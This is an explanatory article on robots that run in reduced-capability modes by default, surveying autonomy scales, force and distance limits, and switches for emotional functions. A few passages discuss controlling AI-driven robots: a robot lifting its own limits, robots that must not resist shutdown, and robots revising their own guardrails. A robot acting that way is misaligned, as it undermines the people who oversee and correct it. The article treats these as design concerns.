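# Robots that run at reduced capability by default: graded operating modes in humanoid and companion robots

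## What a graded operating mode is and where the idea comes from

An operating mode is a named setting that determines which of a robot's functions may run and within what limits. Operating modes are graded when some allow the robot much less than others. The design idea discussed here adds a low default, a rule that the robot stays in the most limited mode that is still useful unless there is a reason to leave it. Under this rule, a humanoid (a robot shaped roughly like a human) or a companion robot (one meant mainly for company) would spend most of the day with little strength, little initiative and little or no emotional behaviour, and would regain those functions when a task or an emergency required them.

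The parts of this scheme come from computer security, AI safety, research on human control of machines, and the engineering of robots that cope with faults. They don't always fit together, and nobody seems to have published a design that combines them all.

Moving to a mode that allows more is escalation, and moving back to one that allows less is de-escalation. Both take time, since a robot that is carrying a pan of hot water when its mode changes is still carrying it afterwards. The interval in which the robot passes from the old limits to the new ones is the mode transition. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are launching a research lab for the safety of AI that acts physically, argue that it is difficult to define which physical states of a robot, and which moves between them, are safe, and just as difficult to check that the robot keeps to them. Their example is a kitchen with a child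 in it, where there are too many possible scenarios for anyone to list the safe ones in advance. Their argument applies to any change of physical state, and a mode transition is an additional change that the designer has chosen to introduce.

What a robot is able to do (its capability) differs from what it may do here and now (its permission). A mode always changes permission. Some ways of enforcing a mode also temporarily remove capability, for instance by cutting the current to the arm motors.

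A low operating mode differs from an emergency stop, which is triggered by danger, ends the robot's motion, and leaves it unusable until somebody restarts it. A robot in a low mode is still working and can answer a question or listen for a cry from the next room. The difference is even larger for a two-legged robot, which stays upright only through continuous powered correction (dynamic stability), so cutting its power can make it fall on whoever is nearby.

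A permanently weaker robot is a more serious alternative to a graded one. If a home robot never has to support a person's weight, the manufacturer can fit motors too small to do much harm, and no software fault, intruder or misunderstood instruction can make them more powerful. A graded robot has strong motors and relies on some restraint to limit them, so the hazard remains, but the owner can use the full strength when it is needed. The better choice depends on how often that happens and how reliable the restraint is. For a robot whose hardest job is folding towels, the weaker design is probably better.

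### Three older ideas

The idea of grades goes back at least to 1978, when Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank listed ten levels of automation in a report on remotely operated undersea vehicles. At the lowest level, a person does everything up to handing the job to the computer to carry out. Around the middle, the computer proposes an action and waits for approval. At the highest level, the computer does the whole job and decides whether to tell anyone. The list grades only who makes the decisions, and a robot with arms would need to be graded on more than that.

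The idea of a low default comes more directly from computer security. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege: every program and user should have only the privileges needed for the current job, which limits the damage a program can do when it goes wrong. The paper also describes fail-safe defaults, under which a system starts with no access and grants it for a reason, instead of starting with full access and listing exceptions. The low default applies both principles to a robot's motors and behaviour. The analogy is imperfect because a program that loses permission to write to a file only gets an error message, while a robot can fall if it loses permission to use its legs in mid-stride.

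In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed deliberately limiting an AI's intellectual abilities or its access to information, for example by running it on slow hardware. He called this stunting. He noted that a heavily stunted system is of little use, while a lightly stunted one may still be dangerous. He was writing about machines far more intelligent than people, but the case for graded modes in a home robot doesn't depend on that part of his argument. Graded modes are meant to avoid the tradeoff between usefulness and safety by making the limit reversible, but the wrong person, or the robot itself, might then lift it.

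### A home robot with four modes

A hypothetical home humanoid might have four modes: rest, conversation, household work and emergency help. Specifying what is on in each mode requires a list of what can be switched on or off. Grid Robotics' *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a research roadmap for robots run by general-purpose AI models, provides one such list by dividing control into three layers. System 0, the lowest, keeps the body stable and carries out movement commands in a fast loop. System 1 is a collection of skills that other software can call, such as grasping, walking or locating a cup. System 2 is a large AI model and its surrounding software, which interprets a request, plans, calls the skills and checks the results. An event monitor runs alongside the three layers and tracks the user, the robot's body and the surroundings. It can interrupt the planner, and under rules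 fixed in advance it can slow or stop the motion without waiting for the planner.

The table shows one reasonable way to set the four modes. "Affective subsystem" means the parts of a robot that recognise emotion in people, express emotion, or steer behaviour with emotion-like internal states.

| Function | Rest | Conversation | Household work | Emergency help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event monitor | On | On | On | On |
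| Balance control | Off: seated, joints braked | On if standing | On | On |
| Movement skills | None | Head, gaze, small gestures | Walking, grasping, carrying | Walking and a few rehearsed ways to assist a person |
| Speed and force | Zero | Lowest limits | Moderate, lower near people | Higher, for named actions only |
| Planning and initiative | None | Chooses words and gestures | Plans the requested task only | May act without a command, within the emergency |
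| Affective subsystem | Off | Recognition and expression on | Recognises distress only | Recognises distress only |
| Learning | Off | Remembers preferences if the owner agrees | Records attempts, skills stay fixed | Off |

A resting robot is not fully off, because its monitor must keep running to notice if a person falls. The monitor needs at least a microphone or a camera, which reduces privacy even in the low default mode. The seated posture is also a choice. Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid Factors*, a design framework for humanoids that live and work among people, point out that a humanoid spends energy on balance and posture even when it is idle, which a wheeled robot does not. Sitting with the joints braked saves that energy and removes the risk of the robot falling, but the robot must then stand up before it can help anyone.

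In the architecture of *Envisioning Agentic Robotics*, the planner normally works through the skills, but it may also send movement targets directly to System 0. If conversation mode switches off the grasping skill but leaves that direct route open, the robot can still grasp.

The four modes don't form a simple ladder, either. Write a mode as a list of limits, one for each function:

$$m = (m_1, m_2, \dots, m_n)$$

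Mode *a* is lower than mode *b* if $a_i \le b_i$ for every function *i* and the two are not identical. Rest is lower than the other three. Conversation and household work can't be ranked against each other, because conversation allows more emotional behaviour and household work allows more force. So "the most limited useful mode" has to mean a mode that is sufficient for the present purpose and has no sufficient mode below it, and there may be more than one. For the same reason, a single switch can be an escalation for one function and a de-escalation for another. When the owner stops chatting and asks for the laundry, the limits on the arms rise and the affective subsystem becomes mostly inactive.

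### What home robots can do in late 2026

How much the two upper modes would add today depends on what the robots can do with their limits lifted. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a February review for the research institute Epoch AI, found that most household tasks were still in the laboratory. Folding laundry and tidying a bedroom were the closest to use, while cooking was in the lowest category, early research, partly because timing errors can't be undone and the worst failures are dangerous. Robots took two to ten times as long as people, which matters less if the owner is out. The larger problem was transfer, meaning success in homes and with objects that weren't in the training data. The company Physical Intelligence had shown some transfer for laundry and tidying, but Rivière and Denain found no sign of it in the tidying demonstration by Figure, a Californian maker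 of humanoids.

On 17 September, Figure published a test of how well its robots' skills transfer to unfamiliar homes. According to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, Figure's robots, running the Helix 2.5 control model, completed 56% of trials in 30 such homes, compared with 9% for a model trained without the company's large dataset of human behaviour. Леви's column in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*, reports 237 successes in 420 attempts for Helix 2.5 and gives the other model's success rate as 8.3%.

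According to *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, from the Chinese business outlet 华尔街见闻, a robot had to put away every one of 13 to 15 toys, fold the towels completely and get them into a basket, or make the whole bed, depending on the chore. There was no partial credit, and a single safety intervention by a person counted as a failure. The robots had already practised these three chores elsewhere, so only the homes and the objects were new.

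These are the company's own numbers, and Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that they have had no independent peer review. Taken at face value they are a large advance on February and still a long way from a dependable servant. If each chore succeeds 56% of the time and failures are independent, three chores in a row all succeed about 18% of the time. The headline figure also lumps a toy left under the sofa together with a moment when somebody had to step in for safety, and for the design of modes the second kind of failure matters far more. (A much gloomier number was in circulation in the spring. Ticong (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate*, took it from Stanford's AI Index. It can't be set against Figure's without knowing which tasks and which scoring lie behind it.)

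The best-known home humanoid on order is NEO, made by 1X. In April, 1X (2026) announced that its Californian factory had begun full-scale production, that the new robots were going to its own laboratory and internal home tests, and that it planned the first customer shipments for 2026. On arrival, NEO will be able to do only simple tasks alone. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* gives opening a door as an example and suggests that a task of more than 30 seconds is probably too much. For other tasks, a 1X employee steers the robot remotely at a time the owner has arranged.

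SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, a Czech account of NEO, reports that 1X also blocks the robot from cooking entirely at first. That limit can be removed, while NEO's 30-kilogram weight and soft body are permanent limits meant to make contact with people safer. But NEO as a whole does not run at reduced capability by default. It is meant to work independently in its normal mode, and the owner can bring in a human when a chore is too hard for it.

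Robots' planning is improving faster than their hands. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* reports an early evaluation in which GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general-purpose model, outperformed specially trained robot controllers on many benchmarks without any task-specific training. The roadmap qualifies this result because evaluations of Astra on the same benchmark have differed in the task knowledge they supplied and the number of actions they permitted. If the result holds up, a software update could make a robot already in somebody's home much more capable without any change to its motors. A mode defined by "whatever the robot could do when it was sold" would then loosen without anyone deciding that it should, so the limits have to be defined by specific functions and quantities.

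Emergency help is the mode with the least evidence to support it. None of the six household tasks that Rivière and Denain assessed involves a person in trouble, nor do any of Figure's three. With present technology, a robot could plausibly find its way to someone on the floor and call an ambulance, but on this evidence, a robot that can safely lift that person is still hypothetical.

### Stepping down after a fault, or starting low

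Reduced-capability modes appear in writing on humanoids mostly as a fallback for when things go wrong. The fullest version is the guardrail layer that Liu and colleagues describe in *Humanoid Factors*, which consists of constraints, monitors and fallbacks. The constraints limit force, torque and collision energy, and ban coercion and deception. The monitors track uncertainty, contact forces, the distance to people and cues to their intentions. If a monitor detects a violated constraint or a loss of confidence, the robot slows down, makes a protective stop, hands over to a human or enters a reduced-capability safe mode. *Humanoid Factors* also calls for the robot to lower its speed, stiffness and autonomy as risk rises, before a fallback is needed, and to make its intentions easier to read through gaze, exaggerated motion, sound and light. People must always be able to pause the robot or shut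 it down, and it must not resist.

Much of this carries over to a robot with a low default, which needs the same monitors and limits on force. But such a robot starts with few abilities and gains more when there is a reason to grant them, whereas the guardrail layer leaves a robot its full abilities until a monitor finds a reason to remove some. The event monitor in *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* is like the guardrails in that it slows or stops a robot that was otherwise free to act. Two frameworks are a small sample, and they don't show that nobody builds robots with a low default. *Humanoid Factors* also calls for a "service mode" that separates the motors from the computer during repairs and updates, which restricts the robot even when nothing is wrong. But that mode is for maintenance, and a low default for a healthy robot in everyday use at home is much less developed than the guardrail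 approach.

The two approaches differ on whether the robot should adapt its own guardrails. Liu and colleagues want it to learn and adjust them as users and surroundings change, because fixed rules would be unworkable over years of use. That concern is fair, but if the robot can revise the limits of its low mode from experience, the mode is only as trustworthy as the robot's learning, which is one of the functions the mode was supposed to restrain. A designer could let the robot learn where people like it to stand but prevent it from changing the limit on force.

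The starting mode also affects what happens when a monitor misses something. Suppose the robot is moving a chair and its sensors fail to detect a toddler behind it. A robot that starts with full abilities and relies on the monitor to reduce them keeps moving at full force. A robot that starts in a low mode has already switched up to household work to move the chair, so its force is limited to that mode's moderate maximum, which may or may not be low enough to prevent injury. Now suppose the robot is at rest and the monitor fails to recognise a fall in the bathroom. A robot in the low default mode stays seated, while one with full initiative might have gone to look.

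## What can be turned down: independence, contact, learning and movement

A robot's "capability" consists of several settings, and turning one down usually leaves the others unchanged. These settings include how much the robot decides for itself, how closely it interacts with people's bodies, whether it keeps learning, how fast and hard it moves, and its emotional behaviour. For example, when a 1X employee steers a NEO remotely, the robot decides almost nothing for itself, but its arms are as strong as when it works alone. Switching off its learning wouldn't weaken them either.

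Some published classifications already separate autonomy from a system's other properties. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay about AI agents, argues that developers can deliberately choose an agent's autonomy level, regardless of what the agent can do or where it operates. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Two Axes of Robot Classification* (2026) puts a robot's body on one axis and its autonomy on another, and holds that most bodies can be combined with most levels of autonomy. Two axes are too few for robots in a home, because a humanoid that dusts shelves unsupervised would get the same grade as an identical one that lifts people out of the bath unsupervised.

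### The ARC scales

*ARC*, short for Autonomous Robotics Compliance (Eide and Holt, 2026), proposes a more detailed set of scales. It is a preprint from the company Wybe Labs that has not yet been peer reviewed, and its thresholds are proposals. The scheme has three layers. First, an AI laboratory or benchmark consortium tests whether the robot's AI model stays within physical safety limits. Next, an independent body tests the complete robot. Finally, the operator of a particular site and a named responsible person authorise the robot to do a job there.

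The scales belong to that final layer and grade authorisations, which Eide and Holt call grants. Each grant covers one identified robot doing one class of task at one site. A robot with identical test results in both places could hold a grant for autonomous work in a warehouse and a much lower one in a care home. Eide and Holt separate capability from permission, which they base on where the robot works, whom it serves and who oversees it. In one of their examples, a care-home resident asks the robot for her insulin. Even if the robot can fetch it, it should decline, call a nurse and record the request, without upsetting her.

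Eide and Holt don't trust the AI model to work out such limits alone. They cite Google DeepMind's ASIMOV-2.0 benchmark, in which every leading model broke constraints at least 30% of the time when it had to reason about a robot's body, physics and images together. The models they name (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1) are from 2025, so the figure is probably out of date.

| Scale | Settings, lowest first | Cap on autonomy |
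|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A0 remote control; A1 assisted execution; A2 supervised task; A3 conditional autonomy; A4 limited high autonomy; A5 open autonomy | No route to A5 |
| Contact | C0 none; C1 proximity and interaction; C2 physical assistance; C3 clinical and bodily acts | C2: A2, with live supervision. C3: A1 |
| Environment | E0 controlled industrial site; E1 certified institution; E2 private household | None, but evidence from a lower class doesn't count in a higher one |
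| Learning | LM0 frozen; LM1 gated updates; LM2 learning on site; LM3 learning across a fleet | LM0 and LM1: A4. LM2: A3. LM3: A2, unless each site gates the updates |

At the lowest level of the autonomy scale, a person steers the robot throughout. At A2 the robot carries out a task under supervision, and at A3 it may work for long periods with nobody watching. A5 would mean working without supervision or any boundary on the operation. Eide and Holt deliberately provide no way to qualify for A5 because they think the available evidence can't support it.

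Their claim that a robot at A0 can cause harm only when its operator does is wrong for humanoids. A humanoid has to keep its own balance even under remote control, and it can fall on somebody while the operator is doing everything correctly. A0 is the lowest setting for independence, and it does not limit strength.

The contact scale runs from tasks that involve no contact with people to clinical acts, which health staff still perform, with the robot as an instrument at most. The robot is allowed less autonomy as contact increases. Eide and Holt's reason is that physical assistance requires an understanding of the situation that autonomous robots can't reliably supply. They cite Saplacan and Tørresen (2022), but that is a study of older people's perceptions of social robots, which seems odd support for a claim about what robots can do. The limit on autonomy is still reasonable, since a person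 being held by a robot can't step away from it.

On the learning scale, LM0 freezes the robot's behaviour. LM1 allows changes only through numbered releases that have passed regression tests, which check that an update hasn't broken what worked before. At LM2 the robot learns on the job, so after a month it may behave differently from the robot that the assessors tested. According to The Robot Report, once a robot learns by trial and error, engineers have to test the safety of the learning process as well as the robot's present behaviour. Fleet learning has the lowest cap, probably because a habit that one robot picks up can spread to a robot in a building where nobody has tested it.

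A robot that stops learning keeps whatever it has already learned, including bad habits, so turning learning down doesn't make it immediately less dangerous the way turning speed down does. The lowest learning setting is only as safe as the behaviour it freezes, and a designer would want some way to go back to a tested version.

The settings are separate in the machine, but the caps make some settings limit others. The caps allow 54 of the 96 combinations of autonomy, contact and learning, if the A2 cap on fleet learning is treated as strict. A robot that learns on site must stop learning there before it can move up to A4. A robot at A3 must drop to A2 and have somebody watching before it can physically help a person. Raising one setting can therefore require lowering another, which a single capability setting couldn't represent.

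Eide and Holt's main worked example is a mobile robot that delivers meals in a care home, with made-up scores. The robot scores 920 for respecting its limits but 720 for generalisation (handling situations unlike its training), below the 750 that the assessors in the example want. The weighted average of 857 across all eight scores hides this weakness, so Eide and Holt judge each score separately. The robot starts with autonomy at A2, contact at C1 and learning at LM1. After a good enough record of supervised work, its autonomy can rise to A3, while its other levels stay the same.

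The grant also lasts only while the record supports it. If the robot fails the conditions for keeping the grant, the grant is automatically suspended and drops by one autonomy level. A minor injury or a near miss also suspends the grant, and an injury that needs treatment, or any harm to a vulnerable person, ends it.

Automatic reduction is the part of ARC closest to a low default, but it lowers only autonomy, and autonomy may have nothing to do with the fault. Suppose the meal robot has been putting trays down too hard. At A2 it has a supervisor, and it puts the trays down just as hard. The lower level also needs more staff. A robot that drops from A3 to A2 at three in the morning needs somebody to watch it, and the care home may have nobody free. (The preprint leaves it unclear whether a suspended robot may go on working at the lower level or has to stop.)

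ARC has a fixed sequence for trouble in the middle of a task. The robot secures whatever it is holding, announces its status, withdraws to a safe position, notifies the responsible person and waits. It needs working arms to secure the object and some way of moving to withdraw, so it can't begin by switching its movement off.

### The four modes on these scales

The hypothetical home humanoid with four modes works in a private household, E2. Its modes fall roughly as follows.

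| Mode | Autonomy | Contact | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rest | Below the scale | C0 | LM0 |
| Conversation | A3, for words and gestures only | C1 | LM2 if it stores preferences |
| Household work | A2 with somebody watching, A3 otherwise | C1, or C0 in an empty home | LM0, or LM1 if its recordings feed tested updates |
| Emergency help | A3 to find the person and call for help, A2 to assist physically | C1, then C2 | LM0 |

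The autonomy scale has no level for rest, because even A0 assumes that somebody is operating the robot. Conversation has a higher autonomy level than supervised housework, but the robot is choosing only its words and small gestures. The levels don't indicate what the independence is for, so a designer would have to specify that separately.

The emergency help mode, as first described, conflicts with the caps. It lets the robot act without a command and use a few rehearsed ways of assisting a person. Under ARC it can't do both at once, because physical assistance needs live supervision and a person who has fallen alone in the bathroom has no supervisor. The mode therefore has to be split into two stages. The robot may find the person and call for help at A3, but it may touch the person only once somebody is watching, perhaps a nurse on a video link if that counts as live supervision.

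Today the split does little harm, because nobody has shown that a home robot can lift an injured person safely. It would do more harm if robots became good at this, because the cap would then prevent a robot from dragging its owner out of a smoky room while the call was still ringing. Somebody would have to decide whether the cap should have exceptions.

ARC also sets only a ceiling. A meal robot with a grant at A3 may stay at A3 while idle between rounds, because the scheme has no rule requiring it to go lower. A low default would add that rule, and the robot's operating mode would usually be well below the maximum its grant allows.

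### Gradings of ability

Other gradings describe what a robot can do, without reference to a site or task. According to Robotics & Automation News, the Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Center published one for humanoids in May 2025, the standard T/CIE 298-2025, modeled on the levels for self-driving cars. An L1 robot carries out simple programmed actions, and an L2 robot adds sensing and limited decision-making. An L3 robot does specific tasks autonomously under supervision, an L4 robot works independently in defined situations with a person as backup, and an L5 robot works in any situation without human help. Assessors use 22 primary indicators covering perception, decision-making, physical execution and cooperation with people.

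Long, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey*, propose a similar ladder for intelligent robots in general, from IR-L0 to IR-L4. An IR-L0 robot repeats a programmed action, like a factory welding arm. IR-L1 covers cleaning and reception robots that follow rules, and IR-L2 covers robots that can switch between jobs on a spoken command and avoid obstacles. An IR-L3 robot infers what people want and recognises changes in their emotions. An IR-L4 robot, well beyond anything on sale, works in any environment without human intervention and has empathy and ethical reasoning.

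The IR-L ladder raises autonomy, task difficulty, adaptability and social understanding together, so a robot that can handle several tasks on its own also has emotional intelligence. This is a poor way to set the modes of an existing robot, though it may be a fair guess about how the technology will develop. Household work, as described for the home humanoid, combines a fair amount of planning with very little emotional behaviour, and no level of the ladder has that combination.

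A robot with a low ability grade can still be dangerous. The welding arm is at the bottom of the IR-L ladder, but it isn't safe to stand next to while it works. Robotics & Automation News overlooks this when it suggests adding a Level 0 to the Chinese scale for robots without autonomous behaviour and describes such a robot as safe because it can't act independently. The article partly corrects this by proposing a second scale for potential harm, H1 to H3. A slow household companion of 10 kilograms and an industrial humanoid that can lift 50 kilograms and run at 15 km/h would be far apart on the second scale even if both were L5.

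Neither ladder specifies when a robot should do less. An L4 humanoid is still L4 when it is sitting down with its joints braked, because the grade describes the most it can do. China's separate national framework of February 2026 comes closer. Under it, a robot must enter a safe state if it loses its control connection or meets an unfamiliar situation, such as by freezing or slowly lowering its arms. But this requirement, like the guardrails in *Humanoid Factors*, is a response to problems.

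### Speed, distance and force

ARC has no scale for speed or force, but factories have had rules for both for years. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* lists the four types of operation in ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people. The robot can stop while a person is near, let a person guide it by hand, keep enough distance to stop before contact (speed and separation monitoring), or touch people with limited force (power and force limiting). *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) traces how the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, incorporated this specification and made its distance formula binding.

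Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, give the formula for the protective separation distance:

$$S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

Here $S_h$ is how far the person can move before the robot has stopped, $S_r$ is how far the robot moves before it starts to brake, and $S_s$ is how far it moves while braking. $C$ allows for how far a part of the body can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it, and $Z_d$ and $Z_r$ allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

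If both move towards each other at constant speeds $v_h$ and $v_r$, the robot reacts in time $T_r$, and it then brakes steadily for time $T_s$, the first three terms become

$$S_h = v_h(T_r + T_s), \qquad S_r = v_r T_r, \qquad S_s = \tfrac{1}{2} v_r T_s$$

Take a person walking at 1.6 m/s, the usual assumption, and a robot arm moving at 1.0 m/s with a reaction time of 0.1 s and a braking time of 0.3 s. Before allowances, the distance is

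$$1.6 \times 0.4 + 1.0 \times 0.1 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 1.0 \times 0.3 = 0.64 + 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.89 \text{ m}$$

At 0.5 m/s, with equal deceleration, the arm brakes in 0.15 s, and the distance falls to

$$1.6 \times 0.25 + 0.5 \times 0.1 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.5 \times 0.15 \approx 0.40 + 0.05 + 0.04 = 0.49 \text{ m}$$

More than half of the reduction in distance comes from the person's movement, because the slower arm stops sooner and the person has less time to walk into it. Allowances for intrusion and position error must then be added to both distances. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) uses 8 cm for intrusion and 2 cm for each position error, with sensing fine enough to detect a hand. These allowances would make the two distances 1.01 m and 0.61 m. A camera across a cluttered living room would probably require larger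 ones.

The formula also works in the other direction, giving the highest speed that is safe at the present distance $d$. With steady deceleration $a$ and all the allowances in $C$, Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, write the conventional limit in a form equivalent to

$$v_{\max} = \sqrt{v_h^2 + (aT_r)^2 + 2a(d - C)} - aT_r - v_h$$

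Assuming a deceleration of 2.5 m/s², a reaction time of 0.15 s, an allowance of 25 cm and the same walking speed, the robot may move at up to about 1.4 m/s when a person is 2 m away and 0.56 m/s at 1 m. At half a metre, it has almost stopped. This limit is fully graded because it falls and rises as the distance changes, without anyone choosing a mode.

A conventional speed limiter can make a robot very slow. In simulated runs of 15,000 seconds, Parma and colleagues had a robot arm repeat a pick-and-place job near a person whose movements came from recordings. The conventional limiter held the arm to 15% of its normal speed on average, and it completed 41 cycles. A controller that could swerve around the person completed 994 but strayed badly from its path, which in a home might mean hitting a lamp or another person. Their preferred controller adjusts the arm's speed and lets it swerve only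 within a narrow tube around the path, and its average error was 63% lower than the swerving controller's. The conventional limiter did badly partly because it sets the speed as if the person will keep walking straight at the robot, which people in a kitchen mostly don't do.

Factory robots differ in which speed is the default. The robot cells in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) run at full speed while nobody is near. When a person enters an outer warning field, the speed falls in proportion to the remaining distance, reaching zero at the edge of an inner protective field. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods* describes the more common practice of keeping the robot at a single speed that would be safe in the worst case, and proposes raising that speed when every part of every person is far enough away. This proposal is much closer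 to a low default. When the sensors detect nobody, though, the system must still determine before speeding up whether the room is empty or the sensors are missing someone.

Himmelsbach and colleagues would also let the robot keep a smaller distance from machines than from people, and they show that a thermal camera can pick out a person up to 4 m away. Clothing weakens the signal. This is manageable in a factory but could be harder to manage in a home, where a person on the sofa may be under a blanket.

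Speed and separation monitoring doesn't work for tasks that require touch. If a robot were trying to help somebody out of a chair, it would stop the robot before it reached them. These tasks need power and force limiting instead, so moving from C1 to C2 changes which movement rule applies as well as how much autonomy the robot may have. ISO 10218 sets pressure and force limits for contact with 29 regions of the body, and it treats a trapped body part differently from one that can recoil after a knock.

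The 2025 edition also creates a class of robots with lighter requirements for their safety systems. The moving arm of a robot in this class must weigh no more than 10 kg, exert no more than 50 N and move no faster than 250 mm/s. A low mode could hold a large humanoid to the same force and speed limits, but it couldn't reduce the robot's weight or control how fast it would fall if it toppled onto a child.

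All of this is borrowed from industry. Hartmann and colleagues note that the part of ISO 10218 for robot makers excludes consumer products for the home, service robots that deal with the public, and equipment for lifting people. Legged robots are a further difficulty because the formula assumes that a braking robot stops where it stands, and a biped may need another step or two to stay upright. Sharif (2026), who runs a robot-safety company, noted in *Rethinking robotic safety* in January that the ISO standard for dynamically stable industrial robots was still a working draft, and Eide and Holt listed it in September as still in development.

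### Modes in existing robots

Pleo, a toy baby dinosaur, had graded control well before the present humanoids. Larriba, Raya and colleagues worked on using it to reduce pain and anxiety among children in a Barcelona hospital. Their paper *Externalising moods and psychological states in a cloud based system* (2016) distinguishes four degrees of control. In the first, Pleo acts autonomously, based on internal states that nobody can see. In the second, it is still autonomous, but the adult running the session can see those states on a screen. In the third, the adult changes the states, for example its mood, and Pleo acts accordingly. In the fourth, the adult controls every movement.

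The team chose the second and third degrees for the hospital. They report no comparison of the four, but the reasons are clear. In earlier sessions without a data link, staff could not tell what was wrong when Pleo was in a bad mood, and full remote control needs an adult constantly at the controls. The first two degrees give Pleo the same autonomy and differ only in what the adult can see. The third leaves the choice of movements to Pleo but changes what drives that choice, a difference that none of ARC's scales would measure.

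A current example is OM1, robot software from the company OpenMind. OpenMind's *Modes and Lifecycle* lists five modes for the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot: welcome, mapping, guard, conversation and navigation. The owner can choose a mode by voice or on a screen, and system events can also switch modes. Each mode changes what the robot attends to and which tasks take priority.

OpenMind sorts these modes by job. In guard mode the robot patrols an area with high autonomy, looks for movement or anything unusual, and can notify a person. In conversation mode it concentrates on dialogue. Guard mode probably involves more independence and less contact with people, so the two can't be ranked, just as conversation and household work can't be ranked in the home humanoid. The list has no rest mode, and the descriptions give no limits on speed, force or learning. An owner who switches from guard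 to conversation mode would have to look elsewhere to find out how strong, fast or independent the robot will be.

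## Turning emotional functions off

The affective subsystem has one row in the table of modes for the home humanoid, but a designer can switch off three parts of it separately. Recognition estimates what a person feels from their face, voice, posture or words. Expression is anything the robot does that looks or sounds emotional, such as smiling or softening its voice. Emotion-like internal control uses variables that influence what the robot does next. For example, a "fear" variable might rise near a hot stove and make the robot back away.

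With emotion recognition off, the robot keeps asking where the towels belong while its owner is crying. With expression off, it may notice the crying and phone her son, but its face doesn't move and its voice stays level. With internal control off, it can still smile on command, but the smile no longer reflects the robot's state, and any behaviour that relied on the disabled variables stops.

Expression is the hardest of the three to define, because gaze, sound and light also show people what the robot is about to do. A robot that looks at a cup before reaching for it should still do so when its emotional displays are off.

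### Kismet's drives

Kismet, a robot head that Cynthia Breazeal built at MIT in the late 1990s, had movable eyes, eyebrows, ears and lips, and behaved roughly like an infant with a carer. Breazeal's paper *A Motivational System for Regulating Human-Robot Interaction* (1998) describes three internal drives, for social contact, stimulation and rest. Each drive was a number with a comfortable middle range. When Kismet had no company, its social drive drifted out of that range in one direction, and the robot looked sad and sought out a face. When somebody overstimulated it, the drive drifted out in the other direction, and Kismet showed distress or withdrew.

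A simplified version of such a drive is

$$d_{t+1} = d_t + g - s_t$$

where $d_t$ is the level of the drive at step $t$, $g$ is how much it grows at each step without company, and $s_t$ is the stimulation that the person supplies. Suppose the comfortable range runs from −10 to 10 and $g = 2$. A person who plays gently, with $s_t = 2$, keeps the level where it is. If the person starts waving a toy wildly, with $s_t = 5$, the level falls by 3 at each step. Starting from 0, it reaches −12 at the fourth step and leaves the range. Kismet's face then shows distress, the person calms down to, say, $s_t = 1$, and the level climbs back by 1 at each step.

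The regulation depends on the person seeing Kismet's face and reacting to it. If the designer disables expression, the drive still falls to −12, but the person gets no facial cue to stop waving the toy. Kismet could still turn away, but it would have lost its main way of getting people to adjust their behavior. If the designer disables the drives and keeps the face, Kismet can look distressed only when a script triggers the expression.

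By about 2000, Kismet could also classify a speaker's tone of voice as approval, prohibition, comfort or a bid for attention, but its drives had already worked with simpler cues, such as faces and movement. Kismet's drive for rest is also an early example of a social robot lowering its own activity. When that drive grew strong enough, the robot "slept", which shut out stimulation and let the other drives recover. Breazeal wanted to keep the interaction at an intensity suited to learning. Safety was hardly a concern, since Kismet was only a robotic head on a table.

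In a mobile robot, internal control can matter for safety. Some roboticists copy a fast pathway that neuroscientists associate with fear in animals, so that a crude danger signal changes the robot's movement before slower planning has identified the hazard. In simulations at the Politecnico di Torino, a robot with such a pathway stayed farther from hazards than robots with either of two other controllers. But in a narrow kitchen, a robot that keeps well clear of the stove may back into a person behind it, and it can't take a burning pan off the heat.

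If engineers classify a hazard reflex as part of the robot's emotions, someone who turns the emotions off because the robot is too affectionate may also disable the reflex. The reflex belongs with the limits on speed and distance, which should stay on whenever the robot can move.

### The switch that China has proposed

On 2 December 2026, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) announced a plan for a mandatory national standard on the ethical design of humanoid robots. 周 and 张 (2026), in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, summarised the standard's intended contents for the state news agency Xinhua. A humanoid would have to indicate continuously that it is a robot and have a one-touch control for turning off its emotional mode. The user would have to actively confirm any intimate physical contact. The standard would also limit excessive emotional companionship and forbid robots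 from inducing emotional dependence.

The ministry asked for comments, from 3 to 9 December, on a plan to write the standard. Several news reports, including Eastern Eye's *No romance without consent* (2026) and Clubic's *La Chine veut un bouton pour couper le mode affectif des robots*, incorrectly describe this as a draft standard. As unwire.hk's *中國擬訂人形機械人倫理標準 限制過度情感陪伴* (2026) states, the standard is neither final nor in force. The plan allows 18 months for drafting, according to ABC Color's *China prepara límites al "acompañamiento emocional excesivo" de robots humanoides* (2026), so the text may not be ready until the middle of 2028.

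The reports also differ on when robots identify themselves. According to Eastern Eye, they do so at start-up and then remind users periodically, while according to Xinhua's summary and Global Times (2026), they do so for as long as they are on. Spoken announcements every few minutes would be irritating, so continuous identification probably means something like a light or a permanent mark on the body.

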